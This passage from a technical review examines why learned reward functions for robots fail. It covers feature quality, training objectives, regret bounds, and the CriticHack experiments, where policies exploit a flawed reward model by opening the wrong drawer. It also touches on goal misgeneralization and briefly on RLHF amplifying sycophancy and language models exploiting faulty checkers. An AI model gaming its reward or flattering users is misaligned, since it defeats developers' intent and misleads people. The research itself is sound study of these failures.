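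Li and colleagues also looked for clips with very similar codes and found groups in which different robots pick up or place objects against different backgrounds. This suggests that the code groups clips by action, unlike the CLIP embeddings that grouped by viewpoint. But these are selected examples, so they don't show how often clips of different actions get similar codes because they look alike.

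### Several representations under one reward formula

Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, kept the reward formula the same and compared several representations, including one from their own method, Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL). The formula uses optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to match the frames of the robot's video with those of an expert's. Matching two frames costs more when their representations are further apart. The reward for the robot's frame t is

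r_t = −Σ c(t, t′)·μ(t, t′),

where c(t, t′) is the cost of matching it with the expert's frame t′, μ(t, t′) is the weight that the cheapest plan gives to that match, and the sum runs over all the expert's frames.

Suppose the robot's video and the expert's video have two frames each, and every frame has a weight of ½. The cost of matching the robot's first frame is 0.1 with the expert's first frame and 0.8 with the expert's second. For the robot's second frame, the costs are 0.7 and 0.2. The lowest-cost plan matches the frames in order, which gives rewards of −0.05 and −0.10. If the representation responded mainly to the background, all four costs would be nearly equal, and the robot would get about the same reward whatever it did.

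RAPL learns its representation from videos in groups of three, which a person ranks by preference. Training brings the best video closer to the middle one than to the worst:

P = exp(−d(best, middle)) / (exp(−d(best, middle)) + exp(−d(best, worst))),

where d is the transport distance between two videos. In the simulated experiments, a program ranked 150 such groups using the true reward. Training changed only the last layer of an image network called ResNet-18, which had already learned to classify photographs from the ImageNet collection.

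In the main task, a simulated Franka robot arm must push two objects to a goal area while keeping them together. The policies received the true positions of the robot and the objects, so the representation affected only the reward. The transport rewards all used the same reinforcement learning method and ten expert videos. A second task added more objects, whose colours were irrelevant to the preference. Tian and colleagues also used the reward functions on a different arm, the Kuka, without retraining them.

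The table gives Spearman correlations with the true reward, averaged over 100 videos. They compare the order of moments within each video and, like Kendall's tau, range from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

| Representation or method | Franka | Franka, extra objects | Kuka |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPL | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| ImageNet | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.12 |
| R3M, trained on first-person videos of people | 0.03 | −0.17 | −0.14 |
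| MVP, trained to fill in hidden parts of images | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| MVP, further trained on images of the task | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Direct reward prediction, without transport | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Policies trained with RAPL succeeded about 70% of the time on the main task, as often as policies trained on the true reward. Policies trained with the other methods succeeded at most about 10% of the time. RAPL and the ImageNet version share almost all of their network, so changing the final features was enough to make an uninformative reward useful.

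However, RAPL learned its features from 150 rankings based on the true reward, while the ImageNet features were learned without those rankings. The comparison therefore changed the available information as well as the features. Task data alone were not enough, since TCC, a representation that learns to match stages of a task across videos as XIRL does, used 500 demonstrations and also led to success rates near zero.

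Tian and colleagues explain that TCC captures only progress towards the final image, so pushing one object to the goal counts as progress even though the person wanted both to move together. When they removed this preference from a simpler two-dimensional version of the task, TCC and RAPL reached similar success rates. TCC's features were poor because they left out something relevant. This is a different fault from mixing in the background, and better protection against changes in lighting would not have fixed it.

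Direct reward prediction used the same image network and the same 150 rankings as RAPL, but trained the network to output a reward instead of a representation. Its policies rarely succeeded. Heat maps showed that the robot arm and the background had the most influence on its output. With 300 rankings, the influence shifted somewhat towards the objects and the policies improved. In this case, the poor features resulted partly from the training objective and the amount of data, so they were not an independent cause of the failures.

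The Kuka results are the closest these experiments come to testing old and new features in two domains. With the change of arm, RAPL's correlation fell from 0.59 to 0.47 and that of direct prediction fell from 0.38 to 0.31. RAPL was better with both arms, like version B in the invented table, but both methods lost about a fifth of their correlation. The ImageNet features had no correlation even before the arm changed. RAPL's reward still trained successful policies for the Kuka, about as well as the true reward did. A new arm also changes how the robot moves, so these results don't isolate the effect of appearance.

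In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) later tested RAPL on a physical Franka arm with 20 human rankings per task. They used each reward function to rank 200 more pairs of behaviours, then adjusted an existing policy to favour the preferred ones. The table shows how often the robot then behaved as the person wanted in 15 trials per task.

| Task | Before | RAPL | Direct prediction | TCC | MVP | R3M |
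|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cup by its handle | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Place a fork in a bowl | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Lift a bag of crisps by its edge | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

RAPL scored highest on all three tasks, but some gaps were narrow. With 15 trials, a difference of 0.1 is one or two attempts, so RAPL's lead over TCC on the bag task could be chance. The robot, cameras and room stayed the same, so this experiment supports the case for better features only in the source domain.

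### Changing one ingredient at a time

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments that varied the features and several other possible causes of failure in one set-up. The researchers learned reward functions from pairs of episodes, using the same formula as Brown and colleagues' ranking method. The inputs were measured quantities such as distances, joint angles and forces, not images, so appearance could not be mixed with task information. The researchers also knew which inputs the true reward depended on.

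The largest dataset contained 52,326 comparisons, with labels calculated from the true reward. Policies trained on the learned rewards performed poorly even though the input contained all the relevant information.

| Simulated task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 98% | 60% | 99% |
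| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the reaching task, the arm learned to spin quickly. The learned reward was 45.0 for this behaviour and 3.4 for the good policy, so the ranking was reversed even though the scene had not changed.

In the reaching task, irrelevant inputs were clearly a major cause of failure. Joint angles and rotation speeds don't affect the true reward, but fast rotation was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data. Removing all the irrelevant inputs improved the policies drastically, and each additional one made performance worse.

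In the feeding task, removing irrelevant inputs did not help. The learned reward depended in the wrong way on a relevant input, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. Suppose this position is −10 when the spoon is ten centimetres in front of the mouth, 0 at the mouth and +10 when it is ten centimetres behind. The true reward, which falls with distance from the mouth, would be −10, 0 and −10. A reward equal to the position would match the true reward in front of the face but would be +10 behind the mouth. Most episodes approached from the front, so they did little to distinguish the two, and the learned reward encouraged the robot to move the spoon past the mouth and behind the head. Either examples from behind the head or an input that gave the distance without its sign could have prevented this.

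*Hard-to-compute features.* In a robot scratching task studied by Tien and colleagues, a successful scratch requires contact with the right place, enough movement since the last contact, and limited force. The inputs contained everything needed to work this out, but the reward function failed even after they added data, enlarged the network, removed irrelevant inputs and used perfect labels. Performance rose drastically when they added an input indicating whether the robot had just scratched successfully. This is strong evidence that better features can help when the data and objective stay the same. But the new input supplied part of the answer, and the original failure did not come from inputs that mixed the task with its appearance.

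Larger networks steadily improved the policies only in the feeding task with the largest dataset. In one case, a larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the training data (an EPIC distance of 0.21 against 0.23), but farther from it on the situations that the new policy reached (0.71 against 0.60). More data sometimes corrected the ranking of two policies without any change to the features. In a running task whose true reward depends mainly on forward speed, a reward function trained on 780 comparisons scored its own poor policy above the good one. With 52,326 comparisons, it scored the good policy higher.

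Wrong labels in the comparisons also made the policies much worse, even when accuracy on new pairs stayed high. One simulated person chose the worse episode in less than 3% of pairs. Irrelevant inputs and wrong labels together caused a large loss, so the two can reinforce each other.

When the reward function for feeding had no information about the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled its contents. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward function had all the relevant inputs. A policy that had no information about the food but was trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, so the task was still possible. The 97% is well above the 60% in the main experiment, which suggests that results on this task depend heavily on the set-up.

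These experiments show that irrelevant features alone can ruin a reward function, and that removing them does not always repair it. The experiments cannot show how often image encoders produce such features. Rankings also carry information that expert demonstrations lack, so poor features may cause a different share of the failures in reward functions trained only on expert demonstrations.

### When the features are already clean

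The training objective can make a reward function fail in new situations even when its inputs are simple and accurate. Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *BC-IRL* with a point that moves on a flat surface towards a goal in the centre. The reward function received only the point's position. The four demonstrations, one from each corner, formed an X.

Fu and colleagues' adversarial method, AIRL, learned a reward that was high along the X and low elsewhere. Such methods try to maximise the probability of the expert's episodes, which means minimising

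−R(expert) + log Z,

where R(expert) is the learned return of an expert episode and Z adds up exp(R) over all possible episodes. The objective raises the reward where the expert went and lowers it elsewhere. A point that starts between two arms of the X then gets little guidance, even though its position is known exactly.

BC-IRL instead judges a reward by the policy it trains. It first updates the policy to increase the current reward, then compares the updated policy's actions with the expert's:

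loss = average of (π(s) − a)² over the expert's steps,

where π(s) is the policy's action in state s and a is the expert's. It traces this error back through the policy update to find out how the reward should change. Because the policy explores while it learns, the reward also has to guide it from places the expert never visited. In the example, the result was a smooth bowl centred on the goal.

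Szot and colleagues then trained new policies from starting points between the demonstrated paths. The policies finished 0.04 from the goal with BC-IRL and 0.53 with AIRL, though AIRL's results varied widely across its three runs. After three times as much training, AIRL's distance fell to 0.08. Its reward had a peak close to the goal all along, so much of the failure came from the reward guiding the policy poorly on the way there, not from ranking the final positions wrongly.

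They also tested a simulated arm that had to reach a point in space. The 100 demonstrations used goals inside a cube with 20-centimetre sides. In the hardest test, the goals came from a cube with 55-centimetre sides, about 95% of which lay outside the original cube.

| Side of the cube that contains the goals | BC-IRL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm (as in the demonstrations) | 100% | 96% |
| 25 cm | 100% | 96% |
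| 40 cm | 100% | 94% |
| 55 cm | 76% | 34% |

Unlike the feature comparisons, this experiment tested two versions of a reward function in both the original and the new setting. The inputs and network size were the same, so the difference in results must come from the method, but it may not come entirely from the objective because the two methods also used different learning rates. More demonstrations from the original cube made little difference. In the hardest test, AIRL succeeded 42% of the time with five demonstrations and 38% with 100 in the same set of results.

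Changing the objective sometimes helped less. When Szot and colleagues put an obstacle in the point's path, the final distance was 0.79 with BC-IRL and 0.83 with a method that calculated Z exactly. BC-IRL also needs the expert's actions, which image demonstrations don't contain. None of these tests changed how anything looked, so they cannot show how much the objective contributes to failures when visual features change.

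Better features might also have helped AIRL. If the only input had been the distance between the hand and the goal, a reward learned from nearby goals would probably have applied to distant ones. The failure required both an objective that favours demonstrated places and features that distinguish those places from others.

### When the demonstrations don't contain the answer

Sometimes neither better features nor a better objective can help. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) is a set of small tasks that each test one possible weakness of a learning method. In one, InitShift, an agent moves through a tree of choices. The expert starts at the root and always takes the right-hand branch to the end point with the highest reward. The learner starts on the left-hand branch, where it can reach only two other end points.

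The expert never visits either of these end points, so its demonstrations cannot show which is better. A reward function that gives them 1 and 0 explains the expert's behaviour as well as one that gives them 0 and 1, provided that the expert's own end point scores higher than both. The states are just positions in a tree, so even a perfect description of them would not help. A single comparison between the two end points would be enough to show which is better.

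For the cube, the equivalent would be a new room with two trays, after demonstrations in which the expert only lifted the cube and never put it down. Detecting the trays perfectly would not show which one the person wanted. Most changes of lighting or camera do not cause this problem, because a lifted cube in a new room shares something with a lifted cube in the old one, and a feature that captures what they share can connect the two. A change of domain therefore leaves the reward undetermined in this way only if the new choice depends on something the training data did not cover.

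Another of the tasks, NoisyObs, shows that irrelevant inputs don't always do more harm as their number grows. An agent has to reach the centre of a grid, given its two coordinates and a list of random numbers. One method that learns from comparisons performed better on average with 50 random numbers than with 5 or 500. Freire and colleagues suspect that some randomness kept the policy's behaviour varied, which gave the method more useful comparisons. They also found that one implementation of GAIL did significantly worse on this task than two others. All three used the same features, so the difference came from how they were programmed.

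### What share of the failure belongs to features

The next table compares how much of each failure disappeared after one change. For DiTaR, the failure is the gap between its success rate and 100%. For RAPL and the feeding task, it is the gap in performance from a policy trained on the true reward. For BC-IRL, it is the drop in performance from the original goals to the hardest new ones.

| Experiment | What changed | Shortfall before and after, in percentage points | Share removed | New setting? |
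|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiTaR and the simpler code | Features, including the use of language to learn them | 33 → 6 | 83% | No |
| RAPL and ImageNet features | Features, including information from 150 rankings | about 60 → about 0 | nearly all | No |
| Feeding with and without food inputs | Available information | 95 → 2 | 98% | No |
| BC-IRL and AIRL | Objective and some training settings | 62 → 24 | 61% | Yes, new goals |

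The first two rows show that poor features can account for most of a failure in the setting where the reward was learned. They don't show how much of the further loss after a visual shift is due to features. The Kuka test did move the features to a new setting, but the better features lost about the same proportion of their correlation as the reward they were compared with. In BC-IRL, the features stayed the same while 38 points disappeared, so features cannot explain those points, though better features might have removed them too. In InitShift, features explain none of the failure.

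A modest extension of the DiTaR ablation would give an estimate for visual shift. Li and colleagues would have to run the before-and-after comparison described earlier, of successes and failures, on both the full and the simpler version.

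## How policy training turns reward errors into wrong behaviour

The accuracies and correlations reported so far measure how well reward functions score existing episodes. A policy in training produces new episodes, and each update makes the high-scoring ones more common. If the reward function wrongly gives some behaviour a high score, training moves the policy towards that behaviour. A reward function that makes few mistakes on test data can therefore still train a bad policy. Tien and colleagues trained a reaching arm with a reward function that was 97% accurate on new pairs, and the arm learned to spin.

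*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of learning from human comparisons, treats this as a problem of changing data. Testing the reward model gives its average error over one collection of episodes. Optimisation can concentrate on situations where the predicted reward is much too high, so the trained policy encounters them far more often than they appear in the test set. In a new room, running the policy also produces images unlike any in the reward model's training data.

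### Low error does not guarantee low regret

Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, worked out when a small reward error guarantees a good policy. They define the error as the average gap between learned and true reward over the training data, divided by the range of the true reward. They measure the damage by regret, scaled to run from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst:

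regret = (best return − return of the trained policy) / (best return − worst return).

Suppose a robot chooses one of three behaviours at every step, and its reward function has one mistake.

| Behaviour | Share of training data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the cube | 60% | 1 | 1 |
| Leave it on the table | 39.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Push it into the lamp's shadow | 0.5% | 0 | 1.1 |

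The average error is 0.005 × 1.1 = 0.0055, about half a percent of the reward's range. But the best policy under the learned reward always pushes the cube into the shadow, so its regret is 1.

Fluri and colleagues prove a general version for any tolerated error ε and tolerated regret L. If some policy has a regret of at least L, and everything it does makes up less than a share ε of the training data, then some reward function has an error of at most ε and makes that policy optimal. This reward function only has to be too high for what the policy does and correct everywhere else.

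A low enough error does give a guarantee if the training data cover every combination of state and action. The regret stays below L whenever

ε < ((1 − γ)/√2) × (range of returns / range of rewards) × (smallest share in the data) × L.

In the example, (1 − γ) times the ratio of the ranges equals 1, so keeping regret below 0.5 requires an error below 0.707 × 0.005 × 0.5 = 0.0018. If the shadow appeared in one training frame in a million, the error would have to be below 0.00000035. Fluri and colleagues show that nobody can loosen this bound by more than a factor of √2.

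The smallest share can be zero after a visual shift. If the state includes the scene's appearance, images from a new room never occur in the old room's data, so no level of accuracy in the old room guarantees a good policy in the new one.

Collecting a better mixture of data does not always help. If the tolerated error is 0.01 and a hundred bad policies have no states and actions in common, at least one of them must account for 1% of the data or less, so every possible dataset is unsafe. A robot that can fail in a hundred places on a table, each with its own shadows, might come close to this situation.

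Many developers add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the one that training started from. For any fixed penalty strength, a dataset still permits high regret if the worst policy's behaviour is rare enough in it. If the reward error is small enough, the trained policy is guaranteed only to do better than the reference policy.

These results describe the worst case, in which one bad reward function is enough to make a dataset unsafe, even if no real training method would produce it. Fluri and colleagues expect deep learning to do better than this and leave open how many practical failures their theorem explains. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether policies exploit reward errors in practice. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports a case where this happened. False positives from a prompted vision-language model raised a policy's predicted reward,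 but the policy never completed the task.

### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

Liang and colleagues built Robometer by adapting a vision-language model with four billion parameters. Given an instruction and eight frames of video, it estimates the progress made and the probability of success at each frame. On videos from unfamiliar settings, a version trained only on progress labels produced rankings with a Kendall's tau of 0.31. Adding comparisons between episodes to the training raised this to 0.54, and adding failed episodes raised it to 0.64.

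Liang and colleagues noticed that RoboReward, a competitor to their model Robometer, often gave its maximum score to a robot that had picked up the wrong object. Training then ended the episode early and reinforced the mistake. On a physical arm that started at 20% success, training with RoboReward raised success to 55%, while training with Robometer raised it to 85%.

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues looked for the same fault in Robometer. They used a diffusion policy, which produces short sequences of motor commands by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm, with the upper drawer already slightly open. They counted a wrong-object failure if the robot failed the task and pulled the upper drawer out more than 20 mm further. They read these outcomes from the simulator, so the evaluation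 did not use the reward model.

The starting policy, trained only on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of episodes and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The researchers trained copies of it on different rewards for 5,040 episodes each and tested every copy on the same 512 starting conditions. The table shows the average changes in percentage points.

| Reward used for training | Training runs | Success | Wrong drawer |
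|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True task completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

During training with Robometer's reward, the wrong-drawer rate rose in all five runs, by 9.2 points more on average than under the true reward (95% interval 5.4 to 13.0). The starting policy, training algorithm and number of episodes were the same, so the reward must have caused the difference. A developer who watched only the success rate would have thought training was going well.

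The published method rewards progress and ends an episode when the predicted probability of success passes 0.6. In a related drawer experiment, the prediction passed that threshold for 89% of wrong-drawer openings but only 73% of real successes.

Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different cabinet layout and a starting policy already trained on learned rewards. Training with Robometer again raised both success, by 8.4 points, and wrong-drawer openings, by 3.8. Training with a true reward raised success by 13.3 points and left wrong-drawer openings about the same. Each test used the same starting conditions before and after training, so they could compare individual episodes. Among episodes that had originally failed in some other way, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer openings. Only 45 former successes became wrong-drawer openings. Success could rise along with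 wrong-drawer openings because the new wrong-drawer openings came mostly from episodes that had already failed.

They then ran policies from the first set of experiments on a physical Franka arm, without further training. Three Robometer-trained policies opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of 120 trials, compared with 8.3% for the starting policy and 10.0% for policies trained on true completion. The 14.2-point gap between the two rewards has a wide interval (4.2 to 25.0), but each Robometer policy opened the wrong drawer more often than any policy trained on true completion. Success rose from 10.8% for the starting policy to 17.5% with Robometer and 20.0% with the true reward.

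### Why a failure can grow without outscoring success

Luo and colleagues explain these results with a standard formula for training with a penalty. The training maximises

E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π₀),

where π₀ is the starting policy, KL measures how far the new policy π has moved away from it, and β sets the cost of moving. At the maximum, small shifts of probability between episodes bring no gain. This requires r(τ) − β·log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) to be the same for every episode τ, which gives

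π(τ) = π₀(τ)·exp(r(τ)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies the probability of each episode by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. Adding up the episodes with outcome c gives its new share of all episodes:

p(c) ≈ p₀(c) × [1 + (average score of c − average score of all episodes)/β].

Policy training makes an outcome more common if it scores above the overall average, even if success scores higher. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, found the same condition for chatbots that learn to agree with users' false beliefs.

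On the starting policy's drawer episodes, Robometer's scores averaged 0.32 overall, 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-drawer openings, so the remaining failures must have averaged about 0.18. The table applies the exact formula to these averages, as if every episode with the same outcome had the same score.

| Outcome | Average score | Starting share | Share at β = 0.5 | Share at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
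| Success | 0.64 | 17% | 30% | 96% |
| Wrong drawer | 0.61 | 14% | 23% | 4% |
| Other failure | 0.18 | 69% | 47% | 0% |

With β = 0.5, both successes and wrong-drawer openings replace low-scoring failures, roughly as they did in training. The small advantage of success matters only when optimisation is much stronger. RoboReward's averages follow the same pattern, at 0.95 for both successes and wrong-drawer openings and 0.79 overall.

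The last column is too optimistic because scores vary within each outcome, and strong optimisation favours the outcome with the most episodes among the very highest scores. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues froze the drawer policy and let training choose only which of 24 noise sequences to feed it. In one run, wrong-drawer openings rose from 8 to 54 of 64 episodes and successes fell from 12 to 4, a drop that a developer who measures the success rate would at least see.

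Stopping training early reduces the wrong behaviour but also the improvement in success. With the second starting policy, wrong-drawer openings had risen by 0.7, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.8 points after 10, 20, 30 and 40 rounds of training, and success by 1.1, 3.1, 6.2 and 8.4 points.

The formula describes the end point of an idealised optimisation, but real training takes gradual steps and can create new behaviour. Luo and colleagues reweighted the starting policy's episodes until their average score matched the one reached in training. This predicted a rise of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-drawer openings. Across eight runs, the measured rises were 10.0 and 10.2, so the formula correctly predicted that both would increase but underestimated the rise in wrong-drawer openings by 3.0 points.

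Studies of other models suggest further departures from the formula. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studied language models that an automatic checker sometimes rewarded for wrong answers. The models exploited the checker more when the same shortcut worked across many prompts, and this effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model. The formula omits this influence between prompts because it treats each one separately. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) adds that a bad output with a middling score can stall training. The policy can linger near that output if it scores above the policy's average and is initially more likely than the best output, even though the best output scores higher.

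### How a good average accuracy hides the problem

AUROC, a common measure of a reward model's accuracy, is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. On the starting policy's drawer episodes, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850. When the only failures included were wrong-drawer openings, it was 0.539, barely better than guessing.

The overall figure is an average weighted by how common each kind of failure is. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-drawer openings and 352 were other failures, against which the AUROC was 0.914:

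(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850.

Even if every wrong-drawer opening had outscored every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. With the second starting policy and the policies trained from it, wrong-drawer openings usually outscored successes, with an AUROC of 0.372, and made up 13 of the 16 highest-scoring episodes, but the overall AUROC was 0.813.

To find the cause, Luo and colleagues scored the same videos again with different instructions. When the instruction was about picking up a cup, all scores fell to almost zero. When it was about the top drawer, videos of the middle drawer opening scored higher (0.75) than videos of the top drawer opening (0.60). Robometer's score depended on the kind of task but hardly at all on which drawer the instruction named.

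The reward model's training data included videos paired with the wrong instruction. A possible explanation is that most of those pairs came from clearly different tasks, so the model could tell them apart without using words such as "middle". Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples of the same action performed on another object in the scene.

### Three arrangements of two cubes

If the reweighting rule is right, it should also predict when a flawed reward does no harm. Luo and colleagues tested this by having a robot place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby that was either blue or a slightly different red. The starting policy had learned from demonstrations that stacked the right cube half the time, and it mostly chose a cube by position. A wrong stack therefore replaced a correct one, so the researchers compared the scores of the two outcomes directly.

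Before training, they made a prediction for each of three arrangements. The mixed-decoy average of 0.45 in the table combines their separate averages for the two colours.

| Position of the right cube | Decoy | Score, correct stack | Score, wrong stack | Predicted growth in wrong stacks | Wrong stacks before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Near-red | 0.55 | 0.67 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
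| Second | Near-red | 0.73 | 0.52 | No | 18% → 0% |
| First | Near-red or blue | 0.67 | 0.45 | No | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were correct. In the first arrangement, training on the true reward eliminated wrong stacks, so Robometer caused the increase in wrong stacks. In the other two, training with Robometer raised success to 88% and 84%.

Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from the second position, whichever red cube the robot used. This bias towards an irrelevant feature harmed the policy when the decoy was in that position and helped it when the right cube was there. In the mixed arrangement, Robometer scored blue stacks so low that the policy learned to choose the first position. The policy also chose the first position when the decoy was near-red, even though Robometer scored the second position higher in those scenes. Whether a reward error does harm therefore depends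 on the reward function, the policy and the mix of scenes.

Applying the rule correctly also requires knowing which behaviours can replace each other. In all three arrangements, wrong stacks scored above the average for all episodes (0.30 to 0.34). The version of the rule that worked for drawers would have wrongly predicted that wrong stacks would become more common in two of the arrangements.

### A check before training, and a repair

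The rule needs only episodes from the starting policy, so developers can apply it before training. They run the policy, label each episode as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score all the episodes with the reward model. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the other episodes, training will probably make them more common.

In *CriticHack*, this check needed at most 512 episodes and correctly predicted the result in all nine studies where the researchers updated the whole policy. They made seven of the nine predictions before training. On a physical robot, a person would have to label the videos, which is practical for a few hundred episodes. But the check only covers failures that someone has thought to label and that the starting policy already produces, so it would miss a new exploit that appears during training.

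Luo and colleagues also found a way to repair the reward in simulation. After each episode, they returned every object the instruction didn't name to its original position, rendered the eight frames again and scored them with the same reward model. If the robot had opened the upper drawer instead of the middle one, the new frames showed the middle drawer closed and the upper drawer in its original position. The average score for wrong-drawer openings fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while successes still averaged 0.61.

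Training on this re-rendered reward raised drawer success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer openings by only 1.9 points, about the same as training on the true reward. It left no wrong stacks in the cube arrangement where they had grown to 69%. On the physical arm, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials.

Rendering the frames again without moving the objects back did not help, so the improvement came from moving them back. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object moved by more than a millimetre, ruined the training. It would have denied reward to 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, because they also nudged another drawer too far.

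The repair needs a simulator that can restore and render past states. The repair also hides side effects. A robot that knocked over a glass on the way to the drawer would lose no reward, because the glass would be upright again in the new frames.

Another option is to change the reward using labels. A small classifier trained on simulator outcomes gave wrong-drawer openings an average score of 0.05, below its overall average of 0.12. Training the second starting policy with this classifier as the reward raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-drawer openings. Multiplying the classifier's score by Robometer's improved neither outcome further.

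### What the drawer experiments imply for visual shift

The controlled comparisons in *CriticHack* changed which object the robot handled, where the objects stood and the decoy's colour, while keeping the lighting, camera and background the same. They therefore show how policy training amplifies a reward error, but they don't measure how often a visual shift causes one.

The physical trials come closest. Luo and colleagues scored videos of the starting policy on the real arm and compared the averages by outcome.

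| Setting | Successes | Wrong drawer | All episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Physical robot | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.10 |

In simulation, successes scored slightly higher than wrong-drawer openings, but on the physical robot they scored much lower. The change in appearance could explain this reversal, but the physical averages come from only 13 successes and 10 wrong-drawer openings, and the robot's movements may have differed as well as the images. Robometer's training data also included both real and simulated robots, so neither setting is clearly its source domain.

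The reweighting formula suggests which visual shifts would be dangerous. If a new lamp adds the same amount to every score, the factor exp(r/β) grows by the same proportion for all episodes and the change cancels out. But if the lamp raises the score of one kind of failure above the average of the episodes it is compared with, training will make that failure more common, even if success still ranks first. Testing only for ranking reversals would miss this. Developers who move a reward function to a new room should repeat the check with episodes recorded in that room.

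### Rewards that cannot train a new policy

In the drawer experiments, training started from a policy that already had some skill. Moving a reward to another robot often means training a policy from scratch, and its early attempts look very different from the data used to learn the reward. McKinney and colleagues use the term "relearning failure" for cases where one policy reaches good performance with a learned reward, but a new policy trained on the same reward does not.

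The researchers studied this with a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah. A first policy, the sampler, generated pairs of short episodes. A program ranked the episodes in each pair by their true reward, and the researchers trained a reward function on these rankings. As they trained the reward function, they also trained the sampler on it. They then froze the reward function and trained new policies on it from random starting weights. For each setting, they trained ten reward functions and five new policies per reward function.

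Training the sampler for up to eight million steps instead of one million improved the sampler but made the new policies worse, even though the number of comparisons stayed the same. The longer-trained sampler ran well most of the time, so the comparisons contained few episodes of poor running. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward function learned to distinguish good running from very good running and gave new policies little useful guidance early in training. They did not find the same trend in small grid worlds, so it may depend on the task.

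A different fault appeared in one grid world, where the agent earned reward for staying in an inner room. The sampler rarely left that room, so the data included little about the outer room. Single reward networks sometimes scored squares in the outer room higher than any in the inner room. Some new policies went to these squares and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five networks lowered these false high scores, and every new policy then did at least as well as its sampler. Averaging hardly changed the sampler's own performance, so measuring only the sampler would not have revealed the difference.

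These reward functions were learned from comparisons and did not use images. *EvIL* (2024) reports the same problem with rewards learned from demonstrations. Rewards from conventional methods consistently failed to train optimal agents from scratch, even in the environment the demonstrations came from. Researchers would therefore have to show that a reward can train a new policy from scratch in the old room before attributing a failure in a new room to the visual shift.

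Some rewards pass that test. Liang and colleagues trained versions of Robometer on one set of simulated tasks and used them to train policies from scratch on two unseen tasks. The version that ranked successes and failures most accurately also trained policies fastest, needing a quarter to half as much experience as a simple reward for completion. So better ranking accuracy helps, at least when the test episodes include realistic failures.

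### When the reward is right and the policy is wrong

A policy can behave wrongly in a new setting even when its reward function is perfect. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) describes agents that keep their skills outside the training environment but use them to pursue the wrong goal. In the game CoinRun, the agent earned a reward for touching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles competently but usually ran past the coin to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

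In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. The test mazes instead contained a red line and a yellow gem, so the agent had to follow either shape or colour. It went to the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training reward was correct, but it could not determine this choice because shape and colour had always occurred together. The gripper's shade and the cube's position created the same ambiguity in a reward function.

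Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of this maze to find out what they learned. The agent receives each image as separate red, green and blue values. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line using only the red values or only the green ones. Most agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment, but many chose the line when it was green.

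This apparent preference for shape came mostly from colour. With plain black backgrounds, agents that preferred a green line to a red one also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, as they would if they had learned to look for green. This relationship explained 56% of the variation between agents, so something else mattered too. The agents differed only in the random seed, which set their initial weights and training levels. Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, so a test of a few agents could easily miss such behaviour.

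Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of failure by how the bad behaviour scores on the reward used in training. It scores highly if the reward is wrong and poorly if the policy has learned the wrong goal. A robot that opens the wrong drawer gets 0.61 from Robometer, whereas an agent that runs past the coin earns nothing.

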